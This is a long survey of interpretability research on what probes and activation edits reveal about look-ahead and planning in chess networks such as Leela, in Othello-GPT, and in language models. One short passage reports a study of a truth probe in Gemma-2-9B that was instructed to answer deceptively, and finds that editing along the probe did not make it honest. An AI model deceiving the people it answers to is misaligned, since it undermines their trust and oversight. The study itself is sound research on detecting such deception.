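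Like a powerful probe, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and write back whatever activation leads to the right output. In one set of experiments, language models with untrained weights passed the intervention test perfectly on the task of choosing a name, although they could not do the task. A successful intervention therefore doesn't rule out that the map is doing the computing.

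The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which are too weak to do this. Sutter and colleagues accept that this blocks the trivial result, but point out that it assumes networks store information linearly, which needs its own evidence. Their result casts little doubt on the Sokoban experiments, because Bush and colleagues used fixed directions from a probe with 160 weights and applied the same ones on every square. They also trained the probe only to read the plan, with no feedback on whether its edits worked.

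Even the result of a linear edit has to be judged against the right comparison. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million chess games. They used the direction of a board probe to delete the piece that the network was most likely to move. After the edit, the network assigned 88.8% of its probability to moves that would be legal without that piece.

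The network already gave 41.0% to those moves before the edit, because it always spreads some probability over other pieces. The edit raised this to 88.8%, which is (88.8 − 41.0) / (100 − 41.0), or 81%, of the possible improvement and still a strong result. Edits based on a sparse autoencoder scored barely above 41%, which would look like a partial success to someone who assumed a baseline of zero.

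The team also compared the probe's direction with a random one of the same length. The network's first choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time after the random edit, but only 0.05% of the time after the probe's edit. Replacing the probe's vector with the network's own activation from six tokens later worked badly, leaving only 62.0% of the probability on moves that were legal on the later board. That activation contains much more than the position of one piece, so adding it changes many other things too.

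The strength of an edit also matters. Davis and colleagues found that weak edits did nothing and that edits about ten times stronger than the ones they used produced nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar's earlier study, *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength has to decrease as the game gets longer to keep the output valid. A researcher who tries only one strength can therefore easily get a false negative.

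Random directions are a weak comparison, because most of them have little to do with anything the network computes. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* used a stricter one on a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. The researchers looked for a direction that represents pins, where a piece cannot move because it would expose its own king to attack. A linear probe detected pins well, and edits along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of positions. But equally strong edits along a direction for a broader concept, that an attacking piece is in line with the king, had an even larger effect, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The edits rarely changed the network's recommended move.

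Which way the output changes also matters. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer "true" or "false" deceptively. Removing the probe's direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affects the output. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find which features were responsible. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.1% of the answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both alignment and estimated influence on the output changed 12.1%, although this affected the probe's reading less.

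In a sample of 800 statements, the second kind of edit changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false". The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, and it did not become more honest. Counting only the changed answers could have made a general push towards "false" look like control over whether the model tells the truth.

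## Probing for look-ahead in a chess network

The attempt to find look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero ran into all of these difficulties. The full Leela engine builds a tree of possible continuations, using a neural network to select candidate moves and evaluate positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* studies the network without the tree, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network in a single pass. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network with no tree reached a rating above 2,600 in fast games on Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

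The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Its attention heads can move information between any two of the 64 squares. Its input describes each piece as the player's own or the opponent's, so Leela's designers built in the relative encoding that researchers had to discover in Othello-GPT.

Leela computes a move's final score only from the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner's team guessed that the earlier layers work similarly and store information about future moves on the squares of those moves, so they looked for it there.

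Leela normally receives earlier boards from the game along with the current one, but the experiments required altered boards, which have no believable history. The researchers therefore first trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with or without a history. The new version played as well as the original.

### A weaker network as a filter

The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a best line of at least three moves. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions, two of which used a much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters:

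- The weaker network gave each of the player's moves in the best line a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

This left 22,500 puzzles. The first condition removes easy puzzles, the second ensures that Leela can follow the labelled line, and the third avoids the labelling problem that an uncertain reply would cause. The team chose the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve later results.

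The weaker network also helped to choose the altered boards for activation patching. If an altered board differs too much from the puzzle, many activations change and the patch reveals little about look-ahead. For each puzzle, the team generated a few hundred legal boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

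1. They kept boards on which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%, while the weaker network's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).
2. They dropped boards that were much better for the player, because these had often made some other move extremely good.
3. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least.

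The chosen change ruins the combination but hardly affects the weaker network's output. Patching then finds the information that Leela uses and the weaker network lacks. This information need not come from look-ahead, because Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could also have learned many more patterns.

### Information on the third move's square

The team patched one square at one layer at a time and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move fell. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

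For comparison, they took the largest effect from any of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. This comparison favors the other squares because it uses the most important of about 61 in each puzzle.

The important square changes from layer to layer. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook mate on h4, the altered square, h6, matters most in the early layers because nothing else in the input has changed. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important. In the late layers, g6 becomes important because Leela computes the first move's score partly from the activation there.

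The square of the opponent's reply never stands out in this way, and the team is not sure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Hiding the opponent's best reply from Leela may also not make the first move look any worse. The results are therefore evidence that Leela represents the player's next move, but not that it represents every move in the line.

The team then looked for the component that carries information from h4 to g6. They patched each attention head separately, and L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. For each puzzle, a head has a 64 × 64 table whose 4,096 entries set how much information passes between each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one for information passing from the third move's square to the first's.

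In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one entry to zero cut the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such entries, so it is very unlikely that this one mattered so much for an unrelated reason. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so Leela must often use other routes or not need the information.

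Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The team found that 78 of the 360 heads mostly connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook there would attack. In the heads for the relevant piece, the team blocked all information leaving the third move's square except along the connection for that move. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

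### What the probe adds

The bilinear probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. Even with this difference, the probe could be making a good guess by combining simpler features that only a trained network has, such as attacks and pins.

The team did not measure a baseline for such features, but the filter partly substitutes for one. The weaker network gave the third move a probability of at most 10% even after the first two moves had been played, so the rules of thumb it has learned are not enough to find that move.

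This evidence is inconclusive because the weaker network learned to play whole games, whereas the probe trained on about 15,750 puzzles of exactly this kind. The filter may even have helped the probe, since a classifier can learn to rule out the move that looks most natural to a weak player if that move is never correct. A better test would train the same kind of probe on the weaker network's activations, or on a list of attacks and pins.

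Jenner told Filan that the probe result alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret, and would not have justified claims about how Leela works. The patching and attention experiments don't use the probe. They require more interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead, but they show that the information affects Leela's output.

The probe can read the third move, and information on the third move's square affects Leela's output, but no experiment has shown that these are the same information. Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often made Leela play worse, but that random changes to the activations did similar damage. The team also had no result in which adding a probe direction made Leela choose a different move. The Othello and Sokoban studies did connect what their probes read to the network's output, by editing activations along the probes' directions.

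### Recaptures and sacrifices

The attention result is ambiguous because the first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, often after a sacrifice. Information that seems to pass from the third move's square to the first move's might be going there because that is also the second move's square.

The team therefore analysed the other 17%, about 3,800 puzzles, separately. In these, blocking the entry from the third move's square to the second's had even less effect than blocking the one from the third to the first, so the second move's square was not the important one.

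But nearly all the effects were much weaker in these puzzles. For L12H12 the pattern reversed, and zeroing the other 4,095 entries had a larger effect than removing the single entry. The head may function differently in such positions. The averages for the whole set therefore depend on its large share of sacrifices and would probably be lower for puzzles chosen differently.

The team suggests that some components they found may specialise in sacrifices. Jenner also told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect. The team could explain those they examined by hand, but Jenner accepted that these explanations might not convince sceptics.

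### Recognising a combination without calculating it

A head that specialises in sacrifices is consistent with the objection that Leela recognises familiar combinations instead of looking ahead. The commenter who raised this objection suggested that, in the example puzzle, a network might learn that a knight move to g6 often wins when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions one at a time, such as a bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Patching h4 would also disrupt a network that worked this way.

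The two explanations predict different behavior in unfamiliar positions. A network that follows the line move by move could detect the blocking bishop without having been trained on similar positions, but a network that relies on stored patterns would need that training.

The commenter later tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from ordinary games. Leela has a second output that estimates the probabilities of winning, drawing and losing. If Leela finds the first move of a forced mate by calculating the mate, its estimated chance of winning should be high. Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of 1,895 problems with a single winning move, but its estimated chance of winning was only about 40% for the mates it solved, compared with about 30% for those it missed. It also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer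 mates are usually harder for a player who calculates.

Jenner replied that many of these problems might be so hard that Leela had found the first move by luck, because it looked natural. The original study used a filter meant to remove such cases.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The commenter argued against search, meaning deliberately going through possible outcomes. Jenner's team claims only look-ahead along a single line. A network could do that with a mechanism that works just for certain kinds of combination.

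How widely the mechanism applies is still an empirical question. The commenter proposed training a network to choose moves and predict forced mates, with one kind of combination removed only from the mate-prediction data. A network that looks ahead should still predict mates that involve that combination. Jenner expected the result to depend on how broad the missing category was and how much computation the two outputs shared.

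### Correct solutions that the last layers drop

Even if Leela does look ahead, it may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied this with a version of the logit lens, which shows what move a network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. For each layer, they switched off everything the later layers would add and passed the result to Leela's output stage. The moves chosen this way are weaker than the full network's but not meaningless. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 1,082 at layer 10 to 1,670 at layer 13, the second-to-last, and 2,268 for the full network.

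In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. In one, the winning move was a rook sacrifice on g4. Its probability was 88% at layer 10, 61% at layer 13 and 12% in the final output, behind two safer rook moves.

Sandmann and colleagues used nearly the same filter as Jenner's team to collect 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela assigned a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. Leela could therefore finish the combination but did not start it. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

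On these puzzles, the third move's square was again unusually important, and removing the single entry in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The probe was somewhat less accurate than on solved puzzles, but the same probe on an untrained network was also less accurate, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
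|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Highest probe accuracy for the third move (%) | 79 | 90 |
| Leela's estimated chance of winning (%) | 21.6 | 63.0 |
| The same estimate after the correct first move (%) | 75.6 | 88.6 |

The team also tested whether the middle layers need look-ahead to find the solution. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching suggested look-ahead and the correct move was still the first choice at layer 13. Removing a single entry in L12H12 displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the team removed all the other entries in that head. Removing both the single entry and the corresponding entry in another head, which Cruz had identified, raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower limits, because the information may also travel by other routes. But the correct move remained the first choice after both removals in more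 than half of the puzzles, so simpler cues may have been enough there.

The win estimates in the table are relevant to the commenter's test with composed problems. These puzzles come from ordinary games, and Leela's estimate is much higher on those where it plays the solution than on those where it doesn't. The two sets may also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that Leela saw the win.

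Sandmann and colleagues also found that the estimate behaves like an average over Leela's possible moves. For the forgotten puzzles, they averaged the estimates after each legal move, weighted by the probability Leela gave that move. The result was 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. If Leela gave a winning move a probability of 40%, and its estimate was near 100% after that move and near zero after every other move, its estimate for the position would be about 40% even if it had computed the whole combination. A moderate estimate is therefore weaker evidence against look-ahead than the commenter assumed.

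### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers drop the solutions because they favour safe play. They measured this with terms such as king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. For a term c, a layer's preference is:

Δc = Σ_m π(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, s is the current position and s_m is the position after the move. Δc is the average change in the term across moves, weighted by π(m). The late layers gave increasing probability to moves that protect the moving side's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

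To test whether this preference causes the errors, the team calculated the direction in Leela's activations that most increases it, averaged over 10,000 positions from computer games, and then shifted the activations the opposite way. They chose the settings on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The best edit, at layer 13, reduced the weight Leela gives to the opponent's threats and raised the share of puzzles solved in that set from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the same settings, Leela solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

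This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but the edit does more than recover forgotten solutions. In the general set, the edited Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that the original had not solved at any layer. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and attacks, so making Leela less cautious should help even where it had not found the answer. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, almost twice the rate, which suggests that already having a solution helps. The edit gained Leela 519 puzzles but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. The team does not explain how the network implements its caution.

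Leela learns to match the moves favoured by a tree search. When the team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the errors do not come from training Leela to imitate wrong moves.

### Predicting the move from the probe

The forgotten puzzles show that a probe can correctly read part of a plan that the network won't follow. Suppose a researcher treats every correct reading of the third move as a sign that Leela will play the whole line. At the accuracies in the table, about 21,200 correct readings would come from solved puzzles and 6,800 from forgotten ones, so the prediction would be wrong about 24% of the time.

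In practice the probe would be even less useful for prediction, because using it requires the square where the first move lands. Leela's output gives this square for solved puzzles, but it gives the wrong move for forgotten ones, so Sandmann and colleagues supplied the correct square themselves. The probe therefore predicts where the third move will land if the first move lands on a given square. It does not predict whether Leela will play that first move, and a researcher who didn't already know the solution would not know which square to supply.

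Interventions do not remove this problem. In one forgotten mate in two, removing the entry in L12H12 lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Leela was using its look-ahead, but other influences on the output were stronger. The probability fell by 1.79 in log-odds, and the same fall would take a move from 50% to 14%. An effect of the same size in log-odds can therefore change Leela's choice in one position and make no visible difference in another.

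Predicting the move would require knowing the strength of everything that competes with the look-ahead, and the network's last layers weigh these influences against each other. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still Leela's first choice after the last attention heads, until the final multilayer perceptron displaced it. A probe on an earlier layer can't detect this, but it may be more useful for finding abilities that a network's behaviour doesn't reveal. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar cases in language models, where a middle layer contains the right answer but later layers replace it when the prompt contains false examples.

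### Finding features before naming them

The probe could also find only what its labels described, in this case a move on the best line. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, avoided choosing labels in advance. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network, and trained a simpler substitute for each of its multilayer perceptrons and attention modules. The substitute for a multilayer perceptron computes:

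z = TopK(W₁x + b₁),  output = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the input, and TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each number in z is a feature, and training adjusts the weights until the output is close to the original component's. The substitutes for attention are many small heads. Only a few heads are active at once, and each moves a single number between squares.

To explain a particular move, the team removes each active feature in turn and measures how much the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and measure how these affect one another. The result is a network of connected features, which they call a reasoning pathway.

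In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. The pathway for the queen move included features that carry information about a bishop on d3, which protects the queen on h7. It also included a feature for squares that an opposing rook defends. When the team copied this feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

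The pathways also showed that a feature detecting White's pawn on g2 lowered the probability of the mate. When the team removed this feature, the probability rose to 90.6%, about the same as when they took the pawn off the board. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 was giving too much weight to defence. A researcher choosing probe labels in advance would have had little reason to include the effect of that pawn. The finding resembles the caution in the forgotten puzzles, although it comes from a single position in a different network.

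The team compared the pathways of BT4's top two moves across many positions. The two moves shared about 13 of their 100 most influential features. The network therefore seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel, with separate features. A probe trained only on the best line would miss most of what the network computes about the alternative.

This method only postpones the labelling problem, because someone still has to work out what each feature means. For some features, the team wrote a rule and checked it against the squares where the feature was active. In the table, precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature was active.

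| Proposed meaning | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawn | 100 | 100 |
| An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| A check that will win a rook or queen | 71.5 | 11.6 |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate | 67.0 | 10.0 |

The rules fit simple features almost perfectly and tactical ones much less well. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall mainly to rules that are too broad, since the network may split one human concept across several narrower features. A pathway can show that such a feature influences a move even when nobody can describe the feature accurately. The team could not interpret some features at all, and language models did not describe features reliably even when given the board and the squares where a feature was active.

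## How the difficulty changes with the number of steps

Probe accuracy usually falls as targets become more complex, such as moves beyond the third in a chess combination, longer calculations, or words further ahead. This fall has at least four possible causes. The network may lack the information, the label may be too uncertain for any probe to predict, the researcher may have fewer training examples, or the probe may be too weak to extract what the network has stored. Only the first cause would show how far the network looks ahead, because the others could lower accuracy even in a network that represents every step.

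### How uncertainty compounds

Suppose each move in a line is predictable with probability 0.9 given the moves before it. The best guess for a line of n moves is then right with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three moves and 48% for seven. Accuracy would therefore drop by 25 points between three moves and seven, even if the network represented these probabilities perfectly and the probe read them without error.

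Probing for a single later move is slightly easier, because that move may land on the expected square even after the game has left the expected line. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that this happens 20% of the time.

| Move number n | Whole line up to move n correct (%) | Move n alone correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 73 | 77 |
| 5 | 59 | 66 |
| 7 | 48 | 57 |

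This is a true ceiling when the labels come from human games or from text that a model samples at random. In a chess puzzle, the position determines the best line, so a perfect player could predict all seven moves. The calculation still applies to puzzles if 0.9 is the chance that the network's move matches the label at each step. If the network's line has a different fourth move, its fifth, sixth and seventh moves will probably not match the labels either, however clearly the network represents that line.

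Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only positions where every move is clear, but each extra move removes more data. If each move is clear in 60% of positions, 22% of positions remain for three-move lines and only 3% for seven-move lines. Studies of longer lines therefore tend to have either less certain labels or fewer examples.

### Later moves in chess

Cruz extended the study of Leela to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. In seven-move puzzles, the probes were less accurate for each later move by the player, and for the seventh move they were only slightly more accurate than probes on an untrained network. Patching the seventh move's square also had only a small effect on Leela's choice of first move. Cruz concluded that the seventh move is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

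The network may lack information about the seventh move, but the other causes could also contribute. Cruz had about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, a tenth of the number in the original set. If the probe was the same size as before and trained on the same share of the puzzles, it had about 32 weights for each training puzzle, compared with about three in the original study. A shortage of data affects every move in these puzzles, so it cannot by itself explain why the probe scored lower on the seventh move than on the third, although it would lower the score most for moves with a weak signal.

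The labels were probably less certain too. To find enough puzzles, Cruz loosened the filter, requiring Leela to give a probability of at least 50% to only the first three moves, so Leela might have chosen a different fifth or seventh move even after reaching those positions. Playing through each puzzle and counting how often Leela's move matches the label would give a fairer ceiling for each move.

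In puzzles with five moves, the untrained network scored notably higher on the first two moves than on the later ones, so part of the fall in raw accuracy comes from a lower baseline.

The fourth move, which belongs to the opponent, was harder to read than the player's fifth, so distance alone does not set the difficulty. Cruz suggests that Leela represents the opponent's moves less directly. Another possible explanation is that the fourth move's label is less certain, because an opponent in a losing position may have several equally bad replies. The filter checked that the second move was an obvious reply, but it did not check this for the fourth.

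In the patching experiments, the effect also depended on which moves shared a square. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect when the third and fourth moves landed on one square and the fifth on another, as happens when the opponent recaptures. It had very little effect when the fourth and fifth moves shared a square. Cruz found the same ordering for third moves and, less consistently, for seventh moves. In some puzzles, L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first's, also carried information from the fifth's. Leela seems to have mechanisms for particular kinds of exchange that can operate at different points in a line.

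A target can also become more complex by covering several lines at once. Cruz's evidence that Leela considers two lines came from 609 puzzles out of about four million. Each puzzle needed two first moves to which Leela gave at least 30% probability, followed in each line by a reply and a third move that it gave at least 70%. Cruz also excluded checkmates and required the two lines to use different squares for their first and third moves. In L12H12, information seemed to travel within each line, with little mixing between them.

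Patching had smaller effects than in puzzles with one line, largely because Leela had already split its probability between two moves. The smaller effects are therefore not good evidence that Leela represents each line less clearly.

### From piece counts to threats

In an older study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed a single network for targets of very different complexity. The network was from DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The targets ranged from the difference in the number of pawns to the chess engine Stockfish 8's scores for threats and for the whole position. Every probe was linear and had between about 50,000 and 100,000 training positions, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain much of any difference in accuracy between probes.

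The simplest targets are easy to predict but reveal little about the network. AlphaZero's input has a separate entry for each kind of piece on each square, so a linear probe could compute the difference in pawns directly from the input, as a weighted sum. Threats depend on how pieces stand in relation to one another, so the network's computation can contribute more to predicting them.

For many of the targets, probes scored poorly on the input and on an untrained network. In the trained network, their scores rose over roughly the first ten of its 20 layers and then levelled off. These harder targets therefore gave better evidence of computation inside the network than a piece count could.

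Probe scores also changed during training. Stockfish's threat score at first became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. Stockfish's material score, which mainly reflects the pieces each side has, became less predictable from AlphaZero's later layers after 100,000 training steps. The targets stayed the same throughout, so their complexity can't explain these changes. AlphaZero may have developed its own way of judging positions, or its later layers may have dropped information that was no longer useful.

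For the overall evaluation, some of the probe's largest errors seem to come from the label. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst errors on 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the pieces as they stand and leaves most captures to the engine's search. The label therefore included the full value of a queen that was about to be captured, while AlphaZero's activations seem to reflect the capture. A researcher who looked only at the average score would have counted these errors as a failure to represent Stockfish's evaluation.

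### Legal and illegal moves in Othello

*From States to Dynamics* allows a similar comparison within one layer of Othello-GPT. A linear probe was 99.4% accurate at predicting the contents of each square, while another was 89% accurate at predicting whether the latest move was legal. The legality probe's AUROC was 0.94, meaning it scored a random illegal move as more likely to be illegal than a random legal one 94% of the time.

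Legality takes more computation than ownership, so the legality probe's lower accuracy is expected if complex computations are harder to probe. But the two probes also differed in training data and form. The board probe was trained on about 812,000 positions, compared with about 55,000 for the legality probe. It also learned separate directions for each square, whereas the legality probe had to use the same direction for a move to any square. A fairer comparison would use a separate legality probe for each square, trained on as many positions as the board probe.

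The results for different kinds of illegal move fit the claim less well. The probe that sorts moves into legal ones and three kinds of violation was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64 compared with an average of 0.77 across the four categories. These moves should be the easiest violations to detect, because they depend only on which squares already hold a disc.

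The detector that works without labels had an AUROC of only about 0.68. It compares the length of each step between activations, ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖, with the usual length at that stage of the game. It then checks whether this difference changes between the four moves before a given point and the four moves starting at that point. Unusually short steps suggest an illegal move. At the chosen threshold, the detector would wrongly flag 37% of legal moves.

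Most of the gap between 0.94 and 0.68 comes from the weak detector rather than the network, since both methods used activations from the same layer. The detector keeps only the length of each step and discards its direction, which the supervised probe relies on. Measuring the distance between sparse autoencoder features instead raised the AUROC to about 0.75 without any change to Othello-GPT.

### Words and events further ahead

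In ordinary text, the accuracy of probes that predict a language model's future tokens drops quickly with distance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had three large models continue passages of general text, then trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell with each increase in k, and at k = 8 it was about the same as that of a baseline that uses only token frequency.

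The models always chose their most probable next token, so the text so far determined every later token and the ceiling on accuracy was in principle 100%. Uncertain labels are therefore not an obvious explanation. Finding the eighth token would mean working out the seven before it, which the model normally does in separate passes, so the network probably had not yet computed most of this information. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that models do little to prepare for later words in ordinary text.

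The probes may also have had too little data to find a weak signal. In the largest Qwen model, each activation has 5,120 numbers and the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so a probe needs about 778 million weights, but it trained on only about 105,000 positions. Probes at every distance had the same shortage, but it matters more when the signal is weak.

Ma and Rui gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes on the activation at the line break to predict the last word of the second line. That word was about eight tokens away on average, but the probes predicted it far better than they predicted words at the same distance in general text. The probes were trained on only 1,000 couplets, so the failure on general text can't be due to the number of examples alone.

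The rhyming word is easier to predict because its sound depends on a single word that the model has already read. If the first line ends in "fright", words such as "night" become much more likely at the end of the second. Attention can copy information about "fright" to the line break, and a probe could use this to guess "night" even if the model has not planned the line. The general-text baseline is therefore too low for this task, and a better baseline would predict the last word of the second line from the last word of the first.

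To test whether the models used the information at the line break, Ma and Rui replaced the activation there with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions at the best layer. Replacing the activations at all layers together produced it in 67% of completions for Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% for the 13 other models they tested. Most of the other models depended on the last word of the first line throughout, even when a probe could predict the rhyme from the line break.

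Distance also depends on the unit of measurement. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured it in story events. They collected 2,000 stories from four models and used another model to mark the main events, about 12 per story. The probes had to predict whether a coming event would involve a change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. For at least four events ahead in every model, the probes beat a baseline based on how common each type of change was.

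These events can be many tokens away, but the target is much less specific than an exact word. The text also gives strong clues about what kind of event will follow. Jung and colleagues compared the probes with predictors that used just the text so far. The probes were significantly better than both main predictors only for the next event. The network therefore appears to look one event ahead or at least four, depending on the baseline.

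Their study also had less data at greater distances, because an event nine places ahead exists only in stories with at least nine events left. At the greatest distance tested for each model, only 5 to 12 of the 100 test stories remained, so the researchers could not identify a distance at which the information disappears.

### Long calculations with simple results

A result that takes many steps to compute can still be simple to store. For example, the parity of 100 reshufflings is a single bit, which a network could store along one direction that a linear probe could detect. Linear probes detect who owns a disc in Othello and parts of a plan in Sokoban, although both can involve many moves.

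Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this by varying the length of a calculation. They used CODI, a training method that teaches a model to reason in a fixed number of activations instead of written words. The model learns to write out every step of a solution, and also to answer after six unwritten "thought" positions. Their main model was a small transformer with three layers. It received a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and had to start with s₁ = x₁ and repeatedly apply the rule:

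sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

Here "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. Every intermediate value is therefore one of 50 numbers, so a probe for a late value has the same form and chance level as a probe for an early one.

With two updates, the single intermediate value was readable at all six thought positions. With three, both intermediate values were usually readable. With four or more, only the last one or two were readable, even with 31 updates. In the longest chains, a value that took about 30 updates to compute was readable, while values that took far fewer were not.

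The early values probably disappeared because they had little effect on the answer. If xₜ is 10, for example, sₜ can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41. The update merges 50 possible values into five, so the differences between the merged values no longer affect the answer. In general, an update merges values in groups whose size is the greatest common divisor of xₜ and 50. Once the list has included two multiples of 5 and an even number, the values before them no longer affect the answer. With multipliers drawn uniformly from 1 to 49, this takes about ten updates on average. The last intermediate value in a chain of 31 updates therefore depends on many steps, but usually on far fewer than 30.

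If the modulus is prime, no update merges values, so every earlier step still affects the result. Liang and Pan found that with a modulus of 41, even the last intermediate value could no longer be read in long chains, and accuracy fell sharply. The table gives results for several moduli, combined across chain lengths, alongside those for a model that writes out each step.

| Modulus | Updates that merge values (%) | CODI accuracy (%) | Accuracy with written steps (%) |
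|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 66 | 91.1 | 100 |
| 50 | 59 | 44.0 | 100 |
| 46 | 51 | 16.7 | 93.6 |
| 49 | 13 | 20.0 | 100 |
| 41 | 0 | 8.7 | 100 |

The relation isn't exact, partly because some updates merge more values than others. With a modulus of 46, nearly all the merging updates only halve the number of possibilities.

For the modulus of 41, the network got most answers wrong, so the readings most likely failed because it lacked the information. The probes may also have had too few training examples, because Liang and Pan trained them only on problems that the model answered correctly. But the logit lens, which needs no training, also failed to find the last intermediate value. A long calculation can therefore make probing harder by exceeding what the network can compute.

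A second task separated the number of steps from the need to remember them. The model started in one of 50 states and applied a sequence of operations, each defined by a fixed table that gave the next state. Three cases all used five operations but differed in how many of the tables merged states, that is, sent different states to the same next state. When every table did, the intermediate states could be readable throughout. When only some did, mainly the late states were readable, and when none did, the readable sequence disappeared.

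Language models can also hold information about a calculation they cannot complete correctly. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, gave five models descriptions of optimisation problems. When asked, the models often failed to state a problem's properties, particularly properties that required structured computation, but probes recovered some of this information from their activations. The descriptions were in the prompt, so the probes may have done some of the computation themselves.

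Two networks that do the same calculation can differ in what a researcher can read from them. Liang and Pan also trained ordinary transformers on the modulus-50 task, without thought positions or written steps. When the task had five updates, each intermediate value could be read at the next input position in a three-layer network, but a five-layer network showed little or no trace of these values.
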